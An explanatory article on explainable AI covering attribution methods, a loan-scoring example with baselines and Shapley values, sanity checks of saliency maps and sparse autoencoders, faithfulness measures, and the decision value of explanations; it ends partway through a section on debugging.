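# What explanations of AI systems are used for: debugging, anticipating failures, contesting decisions, auditing and monitoring safety

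## What explanations of AI systems are, and who needs them

An explanation of an AI system is information about why a model gave an output or behaves as it does, for someone who has a use for it. The model is the part of the system that turns an input into an output: a loan application into a score, an X-ray into the probability of a tumour, or a question into a page of text. An explanation can be as short as a sentence to a refused borrower or as long as a study of the numbers inside a neural network. The research field that develops methods for explaining AI systems is called explainable AI, or XAI. Researchers also use the term interpretability, but have not agreed on how it differs from explainability. Seven of the 15 language-processing specialists interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) thought the words were interchangeable.

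### Why the code does not give the reasons

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. If a payroll program deducts too much tax, someone can open the code, find the line that computes the deduction and see the mistake. In machine learning, developers instead choose a type of model with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The code contains only the training procedure and the arithmetic the model performs. The difference between a model that detects tumours and one that detects cats lies mostly in the parameters. A large language model has billions of them, and none is labelled with what it does.

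McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that even someone who could inspect a model's whole structure might recognise nothing in it, because the features a model has learned need not match the ones a person would use. For instance, some image classifiers change their answer when noise too faint for a person to notice is added to the picture.

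Accuracy figures don't show which inputs a model relies on. McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks to predict whether an intensive-care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. The networks were right 86.5% and 87.1% of the time. An explanation method then showed that age and gender had almost no influence on one network's predictions and noticeably more on the other's. The network that largely ignored them also relied more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. A regulator with only the accuracy figures would not have known to ask about these differences. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network was less biased, since ignoring age and gender rarely removes bias.

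### Six kinds of explanation

The most widely used kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output, relative to a reference input called the baseline. Some methods change or mask part of the input and record how the output changes. Others use calculus to find how steeply the output changes as the input does. For a photograph, the scores form a heatmap, and for a text, they show which words contributed most.

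A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their debts had been 2,500 lower. This does not show how much each input mattered. One output usually has many counterfactuals, and some are useless to the person concerned ("if you had been ten years younger"), so a method for generating them needs a way to select which ones to present.

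Other methods look for the training examples that most influenced an output. The direct way to measure an example's influence is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results. This takes far too long with a large dataset, so researchers estimate the effect using mathematical methods called influence functions. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an insurer that hoped to tell drivers which past drivers had influenced their premium. The computation was too slow to use with customers. When the insurer ran it anyway, many of the influential drivers turned out to be outliers who affected everybody's premium, even though they were unlike the other drivers.

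If a model is too complex to read, one can also train a simple model to imitate it. The best-known method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a single input, records the complex model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights in the formula serve as a feature attribution. The imitation holds only near the original input and can change with the random choice of copies. A model that is simple to begin with, such as a small decision tree, needs no imitation because the model itself is the explanation.

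Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. A researcher with access to the network can record them and search for patterns that correspond to something recognisable. One technique trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations alone whether the input has some property, such as being in French. Another technique, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The hope is that each feature will have one meaning. Research has moved heavily in this direction. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences. The model classified 31% as concept-based explanation, which includes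 sparse autoencoders, and 18% as feature attribution.

Finally, a language model can explain itself. Its chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before or between its answers and actions, and a user can also ask it afterwards why it answered as it did. These explanations are the easiest to get and to read, and they suit very large models, for which Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees said the usual attribution methods become infeasible. But they are themselves outputs of the model, and a reader cannot tell from the text whether they are faithful, meaning that they describe what in fact produced the answer.

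### A loan model and its baselines

Suppose a bank scores applicants with this formula, income and debt both in thousands:

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt

The bank's model approves anyone who scores 10 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 20 − 12 = 8, so the bank refuses the loan. This model is small enough to understand without XAI, which makes it useful for checking what an attribution means.

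How much each input contributed to the refusal depends on which applicant is used for comparison. The average applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 10 and a score of 17. Another applicant, who has the same income as the refused applicant (40) but a debt of 12.5, was barely approved with a score of 10.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Difference to explain | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
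| Average applicant (income 50, debt 10) | 17 | −9 | −5 | −4 |
| Just-approved applicant (income 40, debt 12.5) | 10 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Income looks like the bigger problem when this person is compared with the average applicant, but it plays no part when the comparison is with an applicant who was barely approved. Both rows are correct. The first comparison explains why this person scores below the typical customer, and the second explains why the bank turned this person down when it approved someone on the same pay. Attributions are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline, yet in practice it is easily left out. In Bhatt and colleagues' study, a firm that explains credit models for banks turned its attributions into sentences such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". A similar sentence for the loan model would attribute 56% of the decision to income if the baseline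 is the average applicant, and none of it if the baseline is the barely approved one. An applicant who heard only the first figure might spend a year looking for better-paid work, when paying off 2,500 of debt would have been enough to get the loan.

Neither row shows that the bank is right to weigh debt so heavily. As McDermid and colleagues stress, these methods describe a model but do not justify it. The reasons for the 0.8 have to come from the people who chose the data and approved the result.

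In this formula the inputs do not interact, so each input's share is its weight times its distance from the baseline. If the bank deducts a further 3 points whenever income is below 45 and debt is above 12, the refused applicant's score drops to 5 and the average applicant's stays at 17. Changing the average applicant's income to match the refused applicant's lowers the score by 5, and then changing the debt lowers it by another 7. If the debt is changed first, it lowers the score by 4, and income then lowers it by 8. The shares depend on the order, and nothing in the model determines which order to use.

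The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, settles this by averaging over every order. Income gets −6.5 and debt −5.5, which splits the 3-point penalty equally and adds up to the full difference of −12. For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The second bracket is therefore the effect of switching input i after those in S have switched, and the first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before i. Much of the Shapley value's appeal is that no other rule for dividing the difference meets the set of fairness conditions behind it. However,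 the user still has to choose the baseline, and the exact calculation takes a lot of computation because the number of sets doubles with every input, passing a billion billion at 60 inputs. The popular software SHAP therefore computes approximations.

### Needs and job titles

The question an explanation should answer depends on who is asking and why. Much early work sorted people by expertise (novices and experts) or by role (those who build a model, those who test it, those who consume its output). In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue that both schemes conflate what people know with what they need. The role of "consumer", for example, covers both a doctor and a patient, who need different explanations of the same diagnosis. An auditor with little training in machine learning may want the same input-by-input detail as an engineer.

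So they describe knowledge separately, including the personal kind that comes from living with a problem, and arrange needs on three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, which they do not expect anyone to achieve directly. Below these come seven objectives:

- debug or improve the model
- ensure compliance with standards or regulations
- work out how to act on an output
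- justify an action that the output influenced
- understand how one's own data is being used
- learn about the subject the data describes
- contest a decision

The lowest level consists of five tasks: assessing whether a given prediction is reliable; detecting mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour; finding out what information the model uses; finding out how different factors influence the output; and learning the model's strengths and limitations. One task can serve several objectives. For example, detecting discrimination matters to an engineer repairing a model, a compliance officer, and a lawyer or activist contesting a decision, although a classification by role would separate them.

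The form of explanation people need still depends partly on their role. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) reports that developers often prefer low-level numbers they can manipulate, while people subject to a decision need plain language or counterfactuals. Problems tend to arise when one group passes an explanation to another. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025), engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have been transparent, but the managers or clinicians who receive it want to know how the prediction would change if they intervened and whether they can trust the data.

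### Six purposes

The simplest way to tell purposes apart is by the event that starts the inquiry and the action that ends it.

| Purpose | What starts the inquiry | What action ends it | A question about the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | An observed error | A change to the model or its data | Why do so many approved applicants with second jobs default? |
| Anticipating failures | A planned release | Release, restriction or delay | For which applicants will the score mislead? |
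| Deciding whether to rely on an output | A single output | Accepting it, checking it or rejecting it | Should the loan officer go along with this 8? |
| Contestation and recourse | An adverse decision | A challenge, or steps towards a different decision next time | Was the debt really 15, and what would bring the score to 10? |
| Audit | An irregularity | A reported finding | Why did refusals in one district double in March? |
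| Testing and monitoring compliance | A standing requirement | Confirmation, or intervention | Does the model still meet the bank's lending standard after the update? |

The content, timing and scope of an explanation depend on what someone will use it to do. An engineer fixing a model needs to know which causes of an error can be removed by changing the model, while a refused applicant needs to know which facts to dispute or which circumstances to change. A regulator approving a system needs a global explanation, which covers the whole model, before anyone uses it. Someone challenging a decision needs a local explanation, which covers only that output, after the decision has been made.

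People may need the same output explained for different purposes. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) discusses systems that flag police officers at risk of an adverse incident, such as unjustified use of force. The internal affairs division must decide whether to believe the flag, and the flagged officer may want to dispute the records behind it. The explanation can also help in choosing a remedy. If it includes a run of high-stress dispatches, a change of duties may help more than retraining, though the factors a model relies on are not necessarily causes. Choosing a remedy falls outside the six purposes, as does scientific discovery. *Goals of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter, describes researchers who predicted almond yields with a model and then studied the model to learn how fertiliser affects the crop.

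### Who has used explanations in practice

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They hoped these tools would help with debugging, monitoring and internal audits, and provide reasons they could give to customers. The other thirty or so described how their organisations had used explanations, and customers were rarely the audience. The main users were machine learning engineers checking models before release, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. One firm had risk analysts review the attributions for its credit models and let loan officers see them, but did not show them to applicants as the reasons for a decision.

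The cause was partly technical, as some methods were too slow and some put private data at risk. Explanations also often clashed with expert judgement because the model had picked up coincidental patterns. These clashes are useful clues for engineers, but organisations were less willing to send such explanations to customers.

Since 2020 the work has become more orderly, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 161 studies of practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. In studies from before 2022, team members improvised explanations with little guidance. Since 2023, studies have increasingly described explicit goals, formal requirements and internal audits of transparency. Nearly all of this rests on what practitioners told interviewers, and only two of the 161 papers ran controlled experiments, so it is decent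 evidence that more organisations have a procedure but weak evidence that the procedure works. At the BBC, explainability was in the written principles, but teams put it into practice in different ways, according to a set of 22 interviews cited in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026).

Explanation methods have changed less than the paperwork. Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 people, all of whom used SHAP, LIME or both, and 11 said their methods were not sufficient for what they wanted. The 14 practitioners interviewed for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* often used the same two methods.

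The intended audience for explanations may have widened since 2020. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods and asked whom the explanations were for, allowing several answers. Of the respondents, 61.8% named machine learning specialists, 50.0% experts in other fields and 29.4% non-experts. However, 70.6% of the respondents were academics, and the intended audience may differ from the people who actually used the explanations. Only 8.8% named compliance with regulations as a goal. About three-quarters said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Yet 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% had either not tested whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were.

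## How to tell whether an explanation is true and useful

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused them mainly because of their low income. Testing the explanation's faithfulness, or whether it is true, requires comparing it with the model. Testing its usefulness requires comparing what applicants achieve with and without it. Some accurate explanations make no difference to anyone's decisions, while some that misdescribe the model still improve decisions.

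### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful to what produced the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as the difference between what the model does and what a human would do with the same input. People easily confuse the two because they know how they would do the task themselves. For example, a heatmap that highlights a dog's face looks right because a person would look at the face. But if the model recognises dogs by the grass behind them, that heatmap is unfaithful. An engineer needs the faithful heatmap, which would highlight the grass, even though it would look like a mistake.

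### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. The test replaces a network's parameters with random numbers. This destroys everything the network has learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change. If a saliency heatmap stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the network had learned.

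They took an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and randomised its layers one after another, from the output back to the input, recomputing the heatmaps at each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact. In a separate test on smaller networks, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained each network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, so it could only guess when shown a new image.

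The heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed when the model's parameters were random. A picture of a bird still produced a crisp outline of a bird after every layer was randomized. The heatmaps did change for the plain gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes with each pixel, and for GradCAM, a coarser method that works from the last convolutional layer. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients on the way from a baseline to the image. Its heatmap still showed the bird, so someone looking at it could easily have missed that the pattern of positive and negative scores lost almost all correlation with the original as soon as the top layers were random.

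The outlines survive because a convolutional layer slides a small filter across the picture, and even a random filter responds differently at an edge than in a flat area. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input also copy some of the picture into the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, an image-processing tool with no trained model behind it, produced pictures strikingly similar to the heatmaps. A viewer who sees the bird's outline may take it as evidence that the network relied on the bird, but it shows only that the photograph contains one.

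A method that fails this check can't help with debugging, because its output would be the same for a good model and a broken one. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a program that turned the parameters into meaningless noise would also pass. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the check as a necessary condition that even naive methods should meet.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges the check itself, reporting that the outcome depends on the images. The experimenters made pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the check on these pictures: it highlighted the object that mattered and gave visibly different results for a random network. This weakens the case for discarding the method altogether, but it doesn't make the ImageNet heatmaps more trustworthy, since they looked the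 same with and without training.

Researchers have since applied the check to the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models. A second language model describes the text each feature responds to, and the usual score measures how well a model can use that description to identify the words or passages that activate the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random parameters. In many settings, features from the trained and random models had similar scores, and both scored well above a control that fed the model fresh random numbers for every word.

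Features from random models tended to respond to one or a few particular words, while those from trained models became less tied to single words in the later layers. A description such as "responds to the word *bank*" can therefore be accurate and earn a high score without revealing anything the model learned. This check exposes a weakness in the score more than in the autoencoder.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged but randomised parts of the autoencoder or held them close to their random starting values. These versions did about as well as fully trained ones: they scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 at picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted edits to the model. An interpretability score of 0.90 is unimpressive when a largely random method gets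 0.87. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) asks researchers to state what task an explanation is for and to test it against an explicit random alternative.

### Why there is seldom a ground truth

Comparing an explanation with the model's real reasons tests whether it is faithful, but only when those reasons are readable, as they are in the bank's loan formula. A large neural network has no readable list of reasons, and if it did, nobody would need the explanation. Asking experts to mark the important part of an image doesn't test faithfulness either, because their marks record what the experts would use, and the model may use something else.

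One way round this is to build a model whose reasons are known. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects a particular arrangement of atoms in a molecule. The networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules. If an explanation highlights the wrong atoms, the explanation method must be at fault.

Matuszek and colleagues tested seven methods and counted a result as perfect only if the method scored every atom in the arrangement above every other atom, in every molecule that contained the arrangement. They built each network in two versions, which differ only in the arithmetic that turns the results for single atoms into a final answer. Integrated Gradients was perfect on 11 of the 14 networks in one version and on only one in the other. Both versions detect the same thing and always agree on the answer, but a user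 who saw two different heatmaps would naturally and wrongly conclude that the networks relied on different atoms. Two methods designed for this type of network, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, mostly did no better than chance. Matuszek and colleagues don't claim that such failures are equally common in networks that learn their weights from data.

Korznikov and colleagues used the same idea to test sparse autoencoders. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others, and checked how many of these features four types of autoencoder could find. All four reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance, but evidently did so largely with the wrong features. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all among the most frequent, and the best found 43%.

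Even in a test model built to have a known answer, the correct attribution can depend on the baseline chosen for comparison. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of such models, defines its correct answers relative to a baseline. Similarly, income's share in the loan refusal depended on which applicant was chosen for comparison.

### Measures that disagree

Without a ground truth, researchers usually change the input and see whether the model responds as the explanation implies. One common measure, comprehensiveness, removes the inputs that the explanation names and records how far the output falls. Another, sufficiency, keeps only those inputs and records how much of the output remains. A third, infidelity, makes many small changes and compares the predicted effect of each with the observed effect:

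infidelity = average of [ φ · I − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

Here x is the input, I is the change subtracted from it, f is the model and φ is the list of attributions. A lower score is better. For the loan formula, the weights 0.5 and −0.8 give a score of zero because they predict the effect of any change exactly.

These measures can contradict each other even when the explanations are true. For example, a model might give 50 risk points for high debt, 50 for a short time in the current job and 60 for a past default. The final score is the larger of the default points and the sum of the other two. An applicant with all three problems scores 100. One explanation names the default and another names the debt.

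| Explanation | Score with only the named factor (sufficiency) | Score without the named factor (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|
| "Past default" | 60 | 100 |
| "High debt" | 50 | 60 |

The default is the better explanation by sufficiency, because it preserves more of the score by itself. But its comprehensiveness is zero, because removing it doesn't change the score, whereas removing the debt lowers the score by 40.

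Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that better methods will not remove this disagreement, because it is not a measurement error. A list of important inputs could mean either that these inputs were enough to produce the output or that the output would have been different without them. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim, but someone first has to decide what the claim is, which comparisons are relevant to it and how to combine the results.

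The purpose of the explanation can settle some of this. American lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered". Shanklin and colleagues point out that the same interpretation gives two example methods, which compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. In the loan example, one comparison puts income first and the other puts debt first. A lender could use either method and still describe its model accurately.

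Removing part of an input also requires choosing what to put in its place. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of image explanation methods changes with what replaces the removed pixels. Some replacements create images unlike any in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange rather than because the missing part was important. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter definition of faithfulness, which requires attributions to predict the effects of input changes of the kinds that occurred in training.

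Some checks are so easy to pass that they provide little evidence. For instance, attributions should add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods designed to have this property pass automatically. In the loan example, shares of −1 for income and −8 for debt would also add up to the required −9.

How well attribution scores match the measured effects of inputs varies a great deal with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared the rankings of inputs by SHAP and LIME with the measured effects of those inputs. The correlations were 0.63 and 0.71 on Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality, which was predicted from 11 chemical measurements that tend to rise and fall together. Random attributions would have scored about zero, so the methods detected some real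 effects on both datasets, but a firm that had validated SHAP on the house prices would have been wrong to trust it equally on the wine data. Results inside language models are weaker still. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered 116 features of a sparse autoencoder and found that SHAP's scores correlated at 0.26 with the size of the effects in the simpler of its two set-ups. The scores had no detectable relation to the direction of the effects.

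### Explanations in words

A written explanation has no scores to compare with measured effects, so one has to test what a reader can infer from it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 language models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

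gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This is some evidence that a model's explanation of itself contains information an outsider lacks.

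But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve.

The experiment supports the moderate claim that self-explanations are informative on average. It shows only that they help with prediction, and it used yes-or-no questions about moral dilemmas or about people described by a few categories. The faithfulness of the reasoning a model writes out as it works matters most for audits, where an investigator may have little other evidence.

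Another recent method trains one model to describe an activation in English and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the score. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions become more informative as this score rises.

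Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Similarly, the name Greenland picks out one island, but anyone who took it as a description would expect the island to be green. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn that nothing in the training forces the descriptions to be faithful, but users still judge them mainly by the reconstruction score. For now, such a description is better treated as a lead to check by other means.

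### Usefulness as a gain in decisions

Faithfulness concerns only the explanation and the model. To measure usefulness, one also has to say who will use the explanation and for what decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, do this with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. Their framework has four main ingredients:

- The state is the fact that the decision-maker does not know, such as whether a patient has a disease.
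- The signal is what the decision-maker sees: the patient's data, the model's output and perhaps an explanation.
- The action is what they choose, for example to order a biopsy or not.
- The utility is a number for how good each action is in each state. In the biopsy example, finding the disease is worth 1, an unnecessary biopsy 0, and no biopsy 0.5.

The practical value of an explanation is the average utility people achieve with it minus the average they achieve with the same data and the system's output but no explanation. This value can be negative. The cleanest way to measure it is to give explanations to a randomly chosen half of users and compare the two groups.

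Guo and colleagues also calculate how much there is to gain. They imagine an ideal agent who knows how the signals relate to the state and always takes the best action. For this agent, an explanation computed from the input and the output is worth nothing:

R(input, output, explanation) = R(input, output)

R is the average utility the ideal agent achieves with the signals in the brackets. The explanation only repackages information the agent already has. It can therefore help people only if they fail to use some of that information and the explanation draws their attention to it. But if a loan officer sees only the score, an explanation may be the officer's only information about the applicant's debt.

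The ideal agent's performance sets an upper limit on how much an explanation can help. With hospital records and chest X-rays, the agent's biopsy decisions scored about 0.12 higher when it used the patient's data well than when it relied on base rates alone, an improvement of roughly a quarter. If this difference were close to zero, no explanation could help much, and there would be little point in running an experiment. A further calculation estimates how much of the 0.12 people already achieve unaided. None of the four types of explanation tested added much to the information already in the human decisions, but those decisions came from applying rules to radiologists' reports, not from observing doctors.

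Guo and colleagues then reanalysed two earlier experiments with human participants. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they did poorly without help. Heatmaps of the important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and similar example reviews raised it by 8. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 (interval 3 to 10). Random highlighting doesn't show which words mattered to the model, so most of the benefit may have come from something else, such as reading more carefully. In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, and the effects of four types of explanation ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. This could have been predicted from the ceilings, since the explanations contained little that participants had not already used.

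The last demonstration was an audit of whether a model had trained on toxic comments. The judge, a language model called Qwen3-14B, saw between one and five features from a sparse autoencoder. One or two features did not change its accuracy, while three raised it by 2 points, four by 3 and five by 4. Three features already gave the ideal agent nearly all the useful information, so the judge was leaving much of it unused. A human auditor might do better or worse.

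*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that the strongest evidence about an explanation comes from real users doing the real task. Experiments with lay people on a simplified task cost less but provide weaker evidence. Measurements without people, such as counting the inputs an explanation mentions, cost the least and are most appropriate once human experiments have shown that the quantity measured matters.

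### A model that is right 80% of the time

A small example shows what an explanation has to do to be worth reading. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. Accepting a right output is worth 1, accepting a wrong one is worth 0, and doing the task by hand is worth 0.7 because it takes time. In the framework's terms, the state is whether the output is right, and the actions are to accept it or to do the task by hand.

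Without any other signal, the best policy is to accept every output, which yields 0.80 on average. Suppose that users who read explanations become suspicious of 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, and do those cases by hand.

| Case | Share of all cases | Value of each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Right, done by hand | 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.056 |
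| Wrong, accepted | 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, done by hand | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.084 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.86 |

The explanations are worth 0.06 per case. They help because only 40% of the suspicious outputs are right, so doing these by hand is better than accepting them. For other alarm rates the gain is

0.14 × (alarm rate on wrong outputs) − 0.24 × (alarm rate on right outputs)

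Each justified alarm gains 0.7 and each false alarm loses 0.3, but correct outputs are four times as common as wrong ones. Acting on alarms therefore helps only if the alarm rate on wrong outputs is at least 1.7 times the rate on correct ones. A perfect alarm would gain an average of 0.14 per output, the maximum for this task.

If the explanations make users equally suspicious of right and wrong outputs, they don't help users tell which outputs are wrong. If they raise alarms on 30% of the right outputs and 30% of the wrong ones, a user who acts on the alarms gets 0.77. The user would do better to ignore the alarms and accept everything, which gives 0.80.

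The explanations also add nothing if the model already displays a confidence score that raises the same alarms, because users then reach 0.86 with the score alone. This is easy to miss in an experiment that compares explanations with no information at all. The gain of 0.06 also leaves out the time spent reading explanations. If that time is worth 0.06 per case, users would do just as well without them.

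None of these calculations depends on whether the explanation is faithful. A faithful explanation may fail to help users spot errors, and an unfaithful one could happen to look odd whenever the model is wrong. Only the alarm rates matter when deciding whether to accept an output. But an engineer who changes the model because of an explanation, or an applicant who pays off debt because of one, is relying on it to be faithful and will waste the effort if it isn't.

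### Are explanations needed at all?

If all that counts is a better result, it may be simpler to measure the result and skip the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept this for some systems. They see no need to explain a machine that sorts letters by postcode or a system that prevents aircraft collisions, because either mistakes have no serious consequences or people have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the system in use. Their argument for explanations applies to the rest, and can be set out in steps:

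1. People want a system to be accurate and also to meet other criteria, such as safety and non-discrimination.
2. For some of these criteria, nobody can write down a complete specification. Engineers cannot list every situation a self-driving car will meet, and a lender may not have thought of every form of bias.
3. Developers cannot train a model to meet a criterion they are unable to specify, or fully measure whether it does.
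4. People can often recognise a bad reason when they see it, even if they could not have named it in advance.
5. An explanation of the model's reasons can therefore expose problems that the measurements miss.

The argument depends on the difference between incompleteness and uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but they can't do the same for a danger that nobody has thought of, which is a case of incompleteness. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations only one of the ways to make such gaps visible.

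The fourth step, which they leave largely implicit, is the most vulnerable. It requires faithful explanations, people who notice what is wrong with them, and enough coverage. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares simplified models, such as those LIME produces, to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. A simplified model of one decision is not evidence that the whole system is acceptable, and someone who does not know where the model stops being accurate may be falsely reassured.

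The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether we need explanations. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), which Andrea Pederferri summarises in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, she argues that interpretability is an unclear concept and that people mostly want it as a means to something else, such as fairness or privacy. She concludes that they should pursue those goals directly and stay open about which tools to use. A bank that wants to know whether it refuses more women than men with the same finances can count the refusals without examining how the model works.

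Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in a 2019 paper on black-box medical decisions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieves pain, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Evidence that these drugs worked justified their use. London would hold AI systems to the same standard and restrict them to tasks for which their accuracy and reliability have empirical support. His argument challenges the third step above, because counting deaths in a trial will reveal a danger even if nobody had thought to list it.

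But a trial only covers the conditions in which it takes place. A model may rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions of use. If the test patients come from the same hospital as the training data, the model will pass. Testing it at a second hospital would be consistent with London's argument, but somebody still has to decide which differences between hospitals to look for. An explanation can suggest a difference that might matter, and a test can then show whether it does. The comparison with drugs also holds only for models that undergo something like a drug trial. Checking a model against past diagnoses is not enough, because it does not show that patients do better when doctors use the model.

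Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a position between the two camps. He considers opacity in medical models a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data it learned from, or for doctors and machines to make good decisions together. He weighs explainable AI against reliabilism, which bases trust on a record of reliable performance, and against models that are simple by design. A good record is informative, but a doctor deciding whether to overrule the model needs to know about the individual patient. In the worked example, a user who knows only that the model is right 80% of the time reaches 0.80, and needs a signal about the individual case to reach 0.86. That signal could be a confidence score, so Krishnan's point still applies.

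Her argument is weaker when people are owed the reasons for a decision. An American lender must tell a refused applicant the principal reasons, even if its statistics on accuracy and fairness are perfect. Those statistics would not help an applicant whose file lists a debt of 15 when the true figure is 12. The loan formula gives 10.4 with the correct figure, so the bank would approve the loan, but the applicant will only know to check the figure if the bank says that debt was a reason for the refusal.

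## Debugging: finding and correcting a model's faults

Debugging is work that starts from an observed error and ends in a changed model. An engineer who learns why a model fails but leaves it as it was has only made a diagnosis. Suppose the bank notices that many approved applicants with second jobs default on their loans. The work then has five steps:

1. Reproduce the error. The engineer pulls the files of approved applicants with second jobs and confirms that they default more often than other people with the same score.
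2. Form a hypothesis. Income from a second job may be less likely to last, but the formula gives all income the same weight of 0.5.
3. Locate the fault, which can lie in the training data, in the training and the parameters it produced, or in the inputs the model receives in use. Here the data have a single column for total income, so no training procedure could have learned to treat the two kinds differently.
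4. Repair it. The engineer splits the column and retrains the model.
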